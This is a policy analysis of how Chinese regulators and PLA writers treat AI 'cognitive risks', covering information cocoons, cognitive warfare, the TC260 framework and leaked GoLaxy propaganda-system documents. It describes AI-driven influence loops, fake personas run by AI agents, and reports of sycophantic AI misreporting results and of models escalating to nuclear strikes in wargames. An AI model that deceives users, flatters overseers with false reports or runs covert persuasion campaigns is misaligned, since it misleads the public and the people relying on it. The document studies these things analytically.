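# Cognitive Risks and Cognitive Warfare in Chinese AI Safety Governance

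## What cognitive risk and cognitive warfare mean in Chinese policy

In September 2024 TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, which lists the dangers of AI and ways to reduce them. It has two entries under the heading "cognitive risks": AI can strengthen "information cocoons", and people can use AI to wage "cognitive warfare". These terms roughly correspond to "filter bubbles" and "disinformation" in English, but the Chinese terms also carry assumptions about security and the Communist Party's place in it.

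### The basic terms

The other terms depend on the idea of a cognitive domain (认知域). Military theorists divide conflict into a physical domain of people, places and equipment, an information domain of data and the channels that carry it, and a cognitive domain of perception, belief, judgement and will. A missile that destroys a radar station acts in the physical domain, malware that feeds the station false signals acts in the information domain, and a rumour that convinces the crew that their government has surrendered acts in the cognitive domain. The rumour may travel over the same network as the malware, but it is intended to change what the crew believes.

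Cognitive warfare (认知战) is deliberate action to change how an opponent's public, troops or leaders perceive and decide. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use a more formal term, cognitive domain operations (认知域作战), for organised operations of this kind in peace and war. Civilian academics often use "cognitive warfare". In *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响*, an article on generative AI and international security, Jia (贾) and Wang (王) (2025) treat cognitive warfare as the link between generative AI and international security. They argue that generative AI lets all kinds of international actors produce material for cognitive warfare quickly and cheaply, and that this material can evolve faster than human writers could manage and pollutes shared information for a long time. They expect this to deepen divisions between states and raise the risk of conflict.

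Cognitive-domain security (认知域安全) is the defensive side, and means protecting a population's beliefs and judgement from hostile or harmful influence. Influence can be harmful without being hostile, as it can be with a video app designed only to keep people watching.

The Framework treats cognitive risk (认知风险) as the risk that AI narrows or manipulates what people know, believe and value. The Chinese heading above the two entries is 认知域安全风险, "cognitive-domain security risks". The translators shortened it to "cognitive risks", dropping "security" and the military-sounding "domain".

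### The information cocoon, from Sunstein to TC260

"Information cocoon" (信息茧房) has a different origin. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in *Infotopia* (2006), a book about how groups pool the knowledge scattered among their members. He used it to describe a communications environment that people create for themselves, in which they hear only what they choose to hear and what comforts them. He worried that groups of such people would make poor decisions with great confidence because they never learn what others know.

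In Chinese usage, platforms create much of a user's "information cocoon." The phrase gained political weight in September 2017, when the website of *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, ran three commentaries against algorithmic recommendation. One warned readers not to let algorithms trap them in an information cocoon. At the time, news apps that picked stories based on each user's past clicks were drawing huge audiences away from outlets with editors. TC260's Framework follows the same usage, describing AI services that collect data on users, infer their preferences and habits, and feed them tailored information.

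This shift in blame gives regulators a company to regulate. The remedy also changes. Sunstein wanted people to encounter opinions they had not chosen. In *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理*, a study of how AI affects political security, Zhang (张) and Xu (徐) worry that AI will leave some groups of users more distant from "mainstream ideology", by which Chinese writers mean the official one. They put part of the blame on a failure of gatekeeping, and their remedy includes stronger human gatekeeping over recommendation algorithms. Chinese media scholars also use "information cocoon" in Sunstein's sense, and a narrow range of news is a reasonable concern in any country. But the term can be used to justify either more variety or more editors, which are different policies.

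### One word for safety and security

English-speaking engineers usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and malfunctions, and "security" for protection against adversaries. The Chinese word 安全 covers both. Food safety is 食品安全 and national security is 国家安全, and the sense is normally clear from context. In documents about AI it often isn't, so translators have to choose each time. On the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), 安全 is translated as "Safety" in the name of the document and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the name of the committee. The English text of the 2024 version has "safety" in its title, "safety and security risks" in a heading, and "ideological security" in its entry on AI-generated content. *On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety* (2023), by researchers in Zhengzhou and at Fudan University, uses both words in its title.

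The breadth of the term 安全 makes it easy for drafters to cover many kinds of risk in one document. A chatbot that invents facts, a thief who copies a model's parameters, a foreign ban on chip exports and a network of propaganda bots are all 安全 risks, and the 2024 Framework covers all four. Drafters working in Chinese don't have to explain why foreign propaganda belongs in such a document, as they would in an English-language standard on AI safety.

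Listing invented facts and propaganda together, with technical countermeasures for each, can make the political judgement needed for propaganda look like another engineering task. Developers can measure how often a model invents facts and work to reduce that rate, but they have no comparable test for whether an accurate, well-argued article is hostile.

Still, the language only permits the combination. The reason Chinese officials want it lies in their doctrine of national security.

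### Political security and the holistic national security concept

Xi Jinping set out the holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观) in April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body he chairs. The concept extends national security well beyond territorial and military matters. Xi named eleven fields, including culture, society, information, ecology and natural resources, and officials have since added others, such as AI and data. The concept treats the security of the people as the purpose of national security, political security (政治安全) as its root, and economic security as its foundation. Article 3 of the National Security Law of 2015 wrote this formula into law.

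In Chinese usage, political security means the security of Communist Party rule, the political system and the official ideology. This definition makes citizens' beliefs a security matter in their own right. If many people stop believing in the system, that is a security problem whether the cause is a foreign intelligence service, a badly designed news feed or their own reading.

Chinese writing on AI applies this doctrine. Zhang and Xu divide the political risks of AI into risks to the state's sovereignty over its networks, to ideology, and to the political system, which they fear people will identify with less. They also think AI can strengthen political security by helping officials identify what people want and track how well policies work. A trade article in Digital Economy (数字经济, 2026) lists "ideological infiltration" (意识形态渗透), data poisoning and the manipulation of opinion among the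 ways AI threatens "public-opinion security". "Infiltration" is the usual Chinese word for unwelcome political ideas from abroad.

So the beliefs that need protection are those of the Chinese public, and the threat can come from foreign governments, domestic companies or other citizens. Faked videos and automated rumours hurt ordinary people, and the formula includes the people's security, so the policy is not merely a pretext for censorship. But the formula does very little for a citizen who wants to hear a good argument against the Party.

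### Who writes on the subject, and with what authority

Chinese texts on cognitive risk range in authority from law to one lecturer's opinion, but foreign commentators often quote them as if they were all "China's position".

The state issues the binding rules in this field, mainly through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC is also a Party office under a second name. Its 2023 measures on generative AI, issued with six other agencies, require services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and companies that violate the measures face penalties.

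The Framework has no such force. TC260 writes technical standards under the CAC's guidance, and it has published a new version of the Framework every September since 2024. For version 3.0, which came out on 14 September 2026, the committee brought in a CAC data and technology centre, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua (新华网), in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The law scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News (央视新闻), in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that the Framework is not compulsory but that regulators can measure companies against it. Companies that expect this will probably not treat the document as optional.

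Guidance can also lead to stricter requirements. Sheehan and Singer (2025) trace this process at TC260 in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. Four months after version 1.0 of the Framework, the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer also find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. If that continues, the Framework's entries on content and belief are more likely than most to become obligations.

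Most of the PLA's actual doctrine is not public. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, issued a trial outline for joint operations in November 2020 but did not publish the text. Outsiders therefore rely on military academy textbooks, the armed forces' newspaper *PLA Daily*, and military journals. A textbook from the Academy of Military Science is fairly close to an institutional view, but a colonel's journal article may be a proposal that superiors have never taken up. Its publication shows only that the topic is open for discussion.

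The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, has powers of investigation under the Counter-Espionage Law. Since August 2023 it has also addressed the public through an account on the messaging app WeChat. Its minister, Chen Yixin, has written about AI as a security question. The ministry's warnings create no legal duty. They are good evidence of what it wants people to fear, but much weaker evidence that a particular foreign operation took place, because the ministry seldom publishes its proof.

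University scholars speak for themselves. Jia, a lecturer at China Foreign Affairs University, and Wang, a professor at Peking University, include the customary statement that they alone are responsible for the text. A major grant from the state's social science fund supported their work, and a smaller one supported Zhang and Xu's. Such grants show which questions the authorities want scholars to study, but they do not make the scholars' answers policy.

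### NATO's definition, and Western talk of manipulation

Western militaries also use the phrase "cognitive warfare", and they have had trouble defining it. In May 2023, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Cognitive Warfare* described it as activities that affect attitudes and behaviour by influencing, protecting or disrupting cognition, to gain an advantage over an adversary. The command, which develops the alliance's future ways of fighting, has since replaced this definition with a shorter one, "the fight for cognitive superiority". Small Wars Journal reports that NATO has approved the concept containing the new definition, and that the wording deliberately makes cognitive warfare the contest itself rather than something one side does to the other. Psychological operations and public affairs are among the tools used in that contest. The command says the fight includes "military and non-military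 activities" at every stage from peacetime competition to war.

A PLA theorist would object to little of that. One organisational difference is that NATO does not count cognition as a separate domain beside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, although an innovation unit of the alliance proposed a "human domain" in 2020. NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, a report from the alliance's chief scientist that does not represent its official position, calls cognition a dimension that cuts across those domains. The US position is even less settled. Rushing, Hersch and Xu complain in *Cognitive Warfare* (2026) that the term is still inconsistently defined, and point out that the 2026 defence act orders the Pentagon to propose a definition. They also object that analysts tend to count how many people saw a message or reacted to it, when neither number shows that anyone's judgement got worse. The same objection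 applies to most Chinese writing on the subject.

Even TC260's pairing of information cocoons with warfare has a Western parallel. Krewson (2025), the architect of NATO's cognitive warfare concept, argues in a personal capacity in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* that feeds built to hold people's attention leave whole societies open to hostile influence. It is unusual, though, for this connection to appear in a civilian list of AI risks, written under the guidance of the agency that regulates both AI and online speech. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes the Chinese idea as the use of public opinion, psychological operations and legal influence to achieve victory. That description roughly matches the PLA's older doctrine of "three warfares" and leaves out the regulators.

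Outside the military, Western governments more often talk about disinformation, meaning falsehoods spread to deceive. The European Union also uses "foreign information manipulation and interference", which is defined by manipulative conduct and so can cover true statements too. The closest Western term to 认知域安全 is the newer "cognitive security". *Smoke and Mirrors* (Catena, Ditrych and Kovalčíková, 2025), a brief for the EU's security studies institute, defines it as protecting "human perceptual and decision-making processes from external manipulation". It argues that governments should look beyond individual false stories to the mental shortcuts and emotional reactions that make people easy to manipulate.

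The two ideas are close on paper, but Catena and colleagues want to stop outsiders from interfering with how people form their beliefs, and they explicitly reject promoting an incontestable truth. The Chinese idea also covers domestic sources of harm and the content of the beliefs. The contrast is not absolute, since NATO's chief scientist counts democratic values and the social contract among adversaries' targets. But those values include the freedom to reject the government of the day, whereas Article 23 of China's National Security Law directs the state to keep the leading role in the field of ideology.

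## How the AI Safety Governance Framework treats cognitive risks

Version 1.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) covers cognitive risks in less than a page. It divides AI risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise when people apply it. The second class consists of cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. A table at the end matches each risk to technical countermeasures, so readers can check how much of each problem the countermeasures are meant to address.

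### The two entries

Section 3.2.3(a), on information cocoons, covers services that profile their users and then give them "formulaic and tailored" information. The AI Safety Governance Framework adds that such a service can also analyse "mainstream public awareness over a certain period", which concerns the public mood rather than any one user. The entry ends by saying that the cocoon gets worse, but doesn't explain whether the problem is that the user loses out, that society becomes divided or that official messages stop getting through. Each would need a different remedy.

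Section 3.2.3(b), on cognitive warfare, covers much more. It includes fake news, images, audio and video; terrorist, extremist and criminal content; and interference in other countries' internal affairs and threats to their sovereignty. It also includes social media bots, which can gain "discourse power and agenda-setting power" and so shape what the public values and how it thinks. Discourse power (话语权) is a common term in Chinese politics for the ability to make one's own account of events prevail.

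Apart from the fake material it mentions, the entry does not require content to be false. Its sentence on bots would cover a thousand automated accounts that repeat an accurate story until it tops the trending list. The entry names no adversary, and its reference to "other countries" would on its face cover influence operations run against them from China. TC260 also does not define cognitive warfare in a way that separates it from advertising, campaigning or ordinary diplomacy.

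### Three countermeasures for two risks

For information cocoons, the table lists only section 4.2.3(b), which calls for strict measures against the abuse of AI systems that dig through users' queries to profile their "identity, preference, and personal mindset". This would deprive some feeds of data they rely on. But a feed can narrow what people see without any abuse, using clicks that they know the app records, and TC260 proposes no test of how varied a feed is. Limits on profiling also would not help with cocoons that people build themselves by following only accounts they like.

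For cognitive warfare, the table lists the profiling measure and two others. Section 4.2.3(a) calls for using technology to identify "unexpected, untruthful, and inaccurate outputs" and regulating them under the law. This measure could stop a propagandist from using a chatbot to write false stories if the company running the chatbot cooperates. Section 4.2.3(c) calls for more research on technology for testing AI-generated content. Even a perfect detector would show only that a machine wrote a post, not who ordered it or whether it was hostile. None of the three measures deals with fake accounts, which are the subject of the sentence on bots.

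Elsewhere in the document, for application risks in general, TC260 recommends public education, a channel for complaints and labels that show where content came from. In its guidelines, it also asks service providers to prevent harm to users' mental and physical health, and asks users to keep minors from addiction and excessive use. This advice is more relevant to people in information cocoons than the profiling clause is, but the document doesn't connect it to them.

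The Framework addresses control of political content separately from cognitive risks. Section 3.2.1(a), on cyberspace risks, lists "ideological security" among the things that AI-generated content can threaten. The corresponding technical measure is to protect models from tampering so that their outputs stay reliable. A politically unacceptable chatbot answer is therefore a content risk, while the cognitive entries are mostly about how the selection and volume of content affect an audience. The two categories overlap, since both include false information.

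### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 changed

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European standards office in China, says this version kept the general structure and added a third class, "derivative risks", for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. Version 1.0 did not have this class, although Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says it did. Version 1.0 listed upheaval in the social order and loss of control over AI as ethical risks within the application class.

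The new class includes two harms that most English speakers would call cognitive, and neither requires an enemy or a false statement. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a warning that human-like AI products can make users emotionally dependent, which then "shapes their behavior". Sheehan and Singer point to the risk that reliance on AI tools could erode people's ability to learn, do research and create independently.

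What happened to the two original entries is less clear. The official announcement of version 2.0 mentions refined risk categories but neither cocoons nor cognitive warfare. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said in a commentary on the CAC's website that the new class went beyond familiar safety topics such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation". This suggests that the subject was still being discussed, but it doesn't show that the entries kept their wording.

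Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, which depend on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. By the last measure, a national news app should rank above a small one that profiles its readers in the same way. Version 1.0 had only sorted risks by type. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) contrasted this with the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements by level of risk.

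Version 3.0, from September 2026, keeps the three classes. Its list of application risks now begins with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, followed by embodied AI, such as robots, and AI's effects on cybersecurity. Wen Yuheng also told CCTV News (央视新闻) that agents and embodied AI have their own headings because what agents do online can now affect the physical world. Version 3.0 again lists emotional dependence and adds manipulation alongside it. TC260 warns that robots with human-like designs, including those for companionship and care, can cause psychological harm.

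The release notice on Xinhua (新华网) mentions neither information cocoons nor cognitive warfare. A later CCTV News summary mentions content identification and traceability, but not the cognitive category. Such summaries leave out most individual risks, so these omissions are weak evidence that TC260 dropped the terms. The change in emphasis is clearer, since the newest headings are about what AI does rather than what it leads people to think.

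The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published two months after version 3.0, sorts these risks differently. Written by researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, it separates "information integrity" risks, which it counts among the most pressing today, from "social cognition and structural" risks, whose effects build up slowly in areas such as employment and education. It does not cover military uses.

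### The binding rules

Companies in China have to follow a separate set of five rules, all of which are in force. The oldest predates the Framework by more than two years.

| Rules on | In force since | Feeds and dependence | Fake content and accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Users can turn off personalised recommendations and delete the interest tags attached to them | Providers may not use algorithms to register fake accounts or manipulate trending lists |
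| Deep synthesis (AI that generates or alters media) | 10 January 2023 | No direct effect | Nobody may use these services to make or spread fake news; realistic synthetic media needs a label |
| Generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | Providers must guard against over-reliance by minors | Providers must stop illegal outputs and correct the model |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | 1 September 2025 | No direct effect | Content needs visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata, which platforms must check |
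| Human-like interactive services | 15 July 2026 | Providers may not induce emotional dependence or addiction | Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI |

The 2022 rules only encourage platforms to break up repetitive content. From November 2024 to February 2025, the CAC and three other agencies ran a campaign that went further. Its first target was information cocoons, and the agencies told platforms to stop keeping users hooked with highly similar content and to offer more variety. They also told platforms to publish how their trending lists work and to act against paid posters who manipulate them. But the campaign was a temporary enforcement effort, and the permanent rules on variety are still weak.

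The rules on human-like AI services go furthest in regulating psychological effects. *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes their target as the "relationship layer" of AI products. The final text, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, applies only to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and exempts customer service, question-answering and work assistants. Providers may not use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions, or make it a goal to replace social contact or control users' psychology. They must remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use, and they may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners.

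Technical standards add detail. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on the safety of generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation, doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models often.

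### A news feed and a bot network

Suppose a news app detects that a reader lingers on stories about falling house prices. It tags the reader as worried about property, and within a month half of the feed is about property. Section 3.2.3(a) of version 1.0 of the framework describes this risk. The matching measure, 4.2.3(b), applies only if the profiling counts as abuse, which is doubtful when the app has asked for consent. The 2022 rules are more useful to the reader because they provide a switch to turn off personalisation and a way to delete the tag. If the reader uses neither option, the app has done little that the permanent rules forbid, although officials running a campaign might object to so many similar stories.

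If someone runs 500 automated accounts that post about a bank's supposed insolvency until the topic trends, the campaign falls under section 3.2.3(b). The measure on untruthful outputs applies if the posts are false and a cooperative company runs the model that wrote them. Research on detection may help the platform notice the pattern. The 2022 rules bar platforms from using their own algorithms to create fake accounts or rig rankings, and the deep synthesis rules forbid using those services to make or spread fake news. The labelling rules also require hidden metadata, which the platform has to look for, but operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers can leave it out. The platform may still flag the posts as suspected AI content if it finds other traces.

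If the bank really is insolvent, most of these tools stop working because the posts are true. The remaining objection is that one person is posing as 500 customers, and Chinese platforms can act on that because they must verify users' identities. But the rules on feeds and generative AI govern services inside China, so they do little about a network that someone in China aims at voters abroad, even though section 3.2.3(b) lists interference in other countries among the risks.

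### Do feeds create information cocoons?

The claim in section 3.2.3(a) is that personalisation narrows what people see and that this narrowing matters. Researchers have more evidence on the first part, and the best experiments come from the United States.

Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that just over half of what the median American user saw came from politically like-minded sources, and about 15% from sources on the other side. In an experiment with 23,377 users during the 2020 election, they cut like-minded content by about a third for a treatment group. That group saw more from the other side, but the researchers detected no change in any of eight measures of attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. Much of what people see on Facebook comes from friends, pages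 and groups they chose, which is closer to Sunstein's idea of an information cocoon than to TC260's.

Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested the algorithm more directly in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months they replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. On Facebook these users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the ranking had been narrowing their feeds somewhat. They also saw more material from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

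These results count against the view that a more varied feed will quickly change minds. They don't rule out effects that take years, or effects on people whose views are less settled than those of American voters in an election. How hostile a feed is can also matter. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) changed how much hostile political content 1,256 users of X saw over ten days. Feelings towards the other party moved by about two points on a 100-point scale. But the study didn't vary how narrow the feeds were.

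The Chinese evidence is more favourable to TC260 but weaker in design. *Echo chamber effects on short video platforms* (Gao, Liu and Gao, 2023) mapped interactions among users of Douyin, Bilibili and TikTok, and found that like-minded groups dominated on the two Chinese platforms. This method can't separate the algorithm's effect from users' own preference for like-minded people. Results from Facebook may also be a poor guide to Douyin, where the algorithm picks most videos and friends matter less. An experiment that switched off personalisation for a random group of Douyin users would help show how much the algorithm contributes, and the 2022 rules already require platforms to let users switch it off.

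It is plausible that information cocoons narrow what people see, but largely unproven that they change what people believe. This is enough to justify letting users turn off personalized recommendations, which does them no harm, but it isn't a strong basis for telling platforms which views to add.

### Political control and harm to users

Sheehan and Singer, both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expect political content to remain the main concern of China's binding AI rules, even though version 2.0 of the Framework covers nearly thirty risks. They say privacy, discrimination and effects on labour have been secondary concerns. They also read the Framework as aimed mainly at Chinese companies and officials, partly because TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later.

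The text of the rules gives them plenty of support. The 2022 rules tell platforms to promote "mainstream values" and to display matching content on front pages and trending lists. A platform could therefore break up an information cocoon by adding cooking videos and Party news, without showing users any unfamiliar political views. In the rules on human-like services, the list of banned content starts with threats to national security and subversion, and self-harm comes in the second item.

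But those rules came out six months after Sheehan and Singer's article and don't fit it perfectly. The ban on virtual partners for minors and the reminder after two hours cost companies money but do nothing to protect the Party from criticism. Geopolitechs finds that regulators narrowed the scope between the draft and the final text and dropped a requirement for human staff to take over conversations in extreme cases. These changes look like ordinary bargaining over consumer protection. Chinese regulators do care about harms to users, but their concern is weakest where protecting users would conflict with political control, as it would for a reader whose information cocoon consists of official news.

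### Harmful manipulation in the EU code

The nearest European counterpart is "harmful manipulation", one of four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the other three as cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act.

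The code addresses what a model makes possible, so it places duties on the developer before and after release. For example, one AI developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) defines tiers of risk by a model's capabilities and sets out safeguards for each tier, and the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that several developers added sections on harmful manipulation to their safety frameworks in 2025. Version 1.0 of TC260's Framework has no equivalent. It calls on developers to catch false outputs but not to measure how persuasive a model is, even though a highly persuasive model can do harm with true statements.

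Chinese regulators cover feeds and chatbots in closely related rules, while the EU code covers only models. The EU regulates feeds through the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling. Chinese users have had nearly the same option since 2022. The Act has no counterpart to China's duty to promote mainstream values. The EU code treats manipulation as a threat to democratic processes and fundamental rights, while section 3.2.3(b) refers to sovereignty and social order.

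## Cognitive warfare in the writing of the Chinese military

TC260 treats cognitive warfare as a risk to society, but China's armed forces also study how to wage it. Chinese military writers have discussed the cognitive domain for about twenty years, and they proposed automating online influence before ChatGPT was released.

### From the three warfares to cognitive domain operations

In 2003 China's leaders added the "three warfares" (三战) to the PLA's regulations on political work. The first, public opinion warfare, uses the media to win support at home and abroad. Psychological warfare tries to weaken an enemy's morale and distort its decisions, and legal warfare uses legal arguments to make China's actions look legitimate and an opponent's actions look unlawful.

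*Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019), a history written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, traces the idea of a cognitive domain to a 2001 Pentagon report on networked warfare. PLA writers were using the idea by 2005, mainly to discuss how enemy commanders make decisions in wartime. They did not yet see the internet as the most important channel.

Zeng Huafeng and Shi Haiming, of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, extended the idea from commanders to whole societies. They wrote about "national cognitive security" in 2013 and, a year later, published a book on "mind superiority" (制脑权), a term modelled on the PLA's older goals of sea, air and information superiority. Zeng named four ways to achieve it: manipulating perceptions with propaganda, cutting people off from their historical memory, changing how elites think, and undermining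 the symbols of national identity. He regarded this as the ultimate form of winning without fighting.

Much of this writing grew out of a worry that China was vulnerable. After the Iranian protests of 2009 and the Arab Spring, PLA writers came to believe that the United States was using social media to bring down governments and could do the same to the Communist Party. By 2016, military journals were also discussing how China could influence foreign populations in peacetime. Military units were later given the task of putting the theory into practice, under the newer name of cognitive domain operations, by developing equipment and training staff.

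In 2018 researchers at Zeng's university listed six technologies for this task. One would measure a target's emotions and motives, and another would put subliminal messages in media. Psychologists have found little evidence that subliminal messages can change convictions. The university had earlier studied subliminal messages as a way to lower Chinese soldiers' resistance to indoctrination. It tried some of the techniques on its students in a class on the three warfares.

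The older ideas persist. Beauchamp-Mustafaga classes cognitive domain operations as a kind of psychological warfare. In a 2023 study for the RAND Corporation, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *China's Information Operations Are Heating Up*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that the core principles "have remained relatively constant" while the technology changed. The biggest difference is that social media can reach soldiers' families years before a war, whereas loudspeakers could reach soldiers at the front.

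### What PLA authors want AI to do

In June 2019, authors including staff from Base 311, the PLA's leading psychological warfare unit, proposed replacing hand-run fake accounts with software that writes posts and chooses when to publish them. After ChatGPT appeared, PLA Daily ran a series of articles on generative AI. Irene Zhang (2023) translated several of them in *The PLA on Generative AI + NYC Meetup!* for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

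Huang Yanlong, Wu Qiong and Jiang Rilie, also of the National University of Defense Technology, described most of the process in March 2023. Software first gathers data about people, works out their interests and values, and groups similar people together. Social media platforms and search engines then deliver material chosen for each group. Finally, the system observes how people behave and updates its profiles of them, and the cycle repeats.

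Mao Weihao, a lecturer at the Army Command College, wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT could quickly analyse public sentiment and create false statements to disrupt it. The software could also help plan cognitive warfare, according to Zhang Tong's South China Morning Post report on Mao's article.

Huang and colleagues also connect the two risks that TC260 lists side by side. They expect an "information bubble" to enclose its targets, who then accept one-sided material and gradually lose their judgement. But the American experiments on Facebook and Instagram give this idea little support.

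Newer papers cover AI-run personas as well as posts. *China's cognitive war machine*, by the pseudonymous blogger Krypt3ia (2026), describes a May 2026 publication from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control about AI agents for cognitive warfare. Such agents could maintain a false identity, remember earlier conversations and coordinate with each other. In February, researchers linked to two of the PLA's top academic institutions published papers on using agents to simulate how opinions spread through a population. Krypt3ia infers that the PLA could test a campaign on simulated people before using it on real ones. A blog is a weak basis for judging these papers, but today's language models can already do much of what the May publication describes.

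### Defence, attack and the American example

PLA authors rarely separate defence from attack. In April 2023, Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan of the Academy of Military Science warned in PLA Daily that ChatGPT could spread American values. They claimed that Chinese text made up only 0.1% of its training data, and feared that people would confide in a chatbot as they would in a close friend and absorb its politics. TC260 added emotional dependence to its list of risks two years later. Chen and Xu also urged readers to learn how generative AI works in "cognitive offense and defense".

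A month later, Wang Ligong and He Bing wrote in the same newspaper about going on the offensive. They recommended getting a story out first, addressing audiences in terms they can accept, and mixing truth with falsehood. Even so, they presented striking first as a way "to achieve defense by offense".

It is often hard to tell whose methods an article is describing. Huang and colleagues attribute several ideas to "foreign militaries" without specifying, as Irene Zhang notes, whether the PLA hopes to use these techniques or expects to face them. This wording lets authors discuss an attack at length without recommending it.

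These accusations are usually aimed at the American military, and some are weak. Wang Wenbo, a columnist for the PLA's social media brand, wrote that Reuters had released thirty deepfake videos during the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, but Reuters had actually identified the fakes and reported on them. According to *Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2026), other Chinese military analysts believe that American officials predicted a quick end to the war in Ukraine to make Russia overconfident. The analysts call the prediction a "cognitive smoke bomb", though a simpler explanation is that the officials were wrong.

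Still, the United States has run covert influence operations against China, so the fear has some basis. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga add that Beijing publicly rates its own messaging and disinformation capabilities below America's. Every military has a reason to say a rival is ahead, because it helps win funding, but this view also fits the fact that Chinese authors have studied American doctrine for two decades.

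### Doubts in the military press

Some of the same publications also discuss risks. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a PLA Daily article about AI that matches human intelligence, Rong and Hu (2025) argue that language models can form intimate relationships with people and change their perceptions, which could let malicious users control a society's will to fight. Both authors work at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu was the chief designer of its first large-scale computer wargaming system.

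But Rong and Hu also expect AI's unpredictability and opacity to create a new "artificial intelligence fog" in war. They cite a wargaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, and they conclude that AI must remain under human control.

In June 2026 PLA Daily warned that sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users even when they are wrong, is a "severe threat" as the military relies more on automated systems, Liu Zhen reported in the South China Morning Post. Sycophancy would be a particular problem in cognitive warfare. Commanders can check whether a bridge is still standing, but they would need software to estimate whether enemy morale is falling, and a sycophantic system would tend to report that it is falling.

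In 2018 engineers at Base 311 wrote that the PLA had done little research on equipment for working on mainstream social networks, and that China needed better language processing. Language models have since solved much of the language-processing problem. A more persistent problem is that the artificial agents in simulated populations do not reliably behave like people. Krypt3ia reports that the Chinese researchers partly acknowledge this.

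### Operations that outsiders have found

The closest match to the loop described in PLA Daily comes from GoLaxy, a Chinese company founded in 2010 by an institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2025, Goldstein and Benson of Vanderbilt University released leaked documents from the company, which total 399 pages according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Lawfare, which interviewed both researchers, reports that the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates fake personas.

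GovCon Exec's *China Using AI Firms for Sophisticated Propaganda Campaigns* reports that GoLaxy had profiles of more than 2,000 American political and thought leaders. The researchers also say GoLaxy ran campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. The evidence of operations in the United States is weaker, and The Record describes them only as possible. Defense One (2025) notes that the documents indicate that GoLaxy worked with senior intelligence, Party and military bodies, but that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control.

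The documents claim that the system "has already produced certain political effects", in a translation quoted by Thomson of The Register. The company was promoting its own product, and it gave no measure of how many people saw the material or changed their minds. GoLaxy told the New York Times that it had not built a bot network or done any work on Hong Kong or elections.

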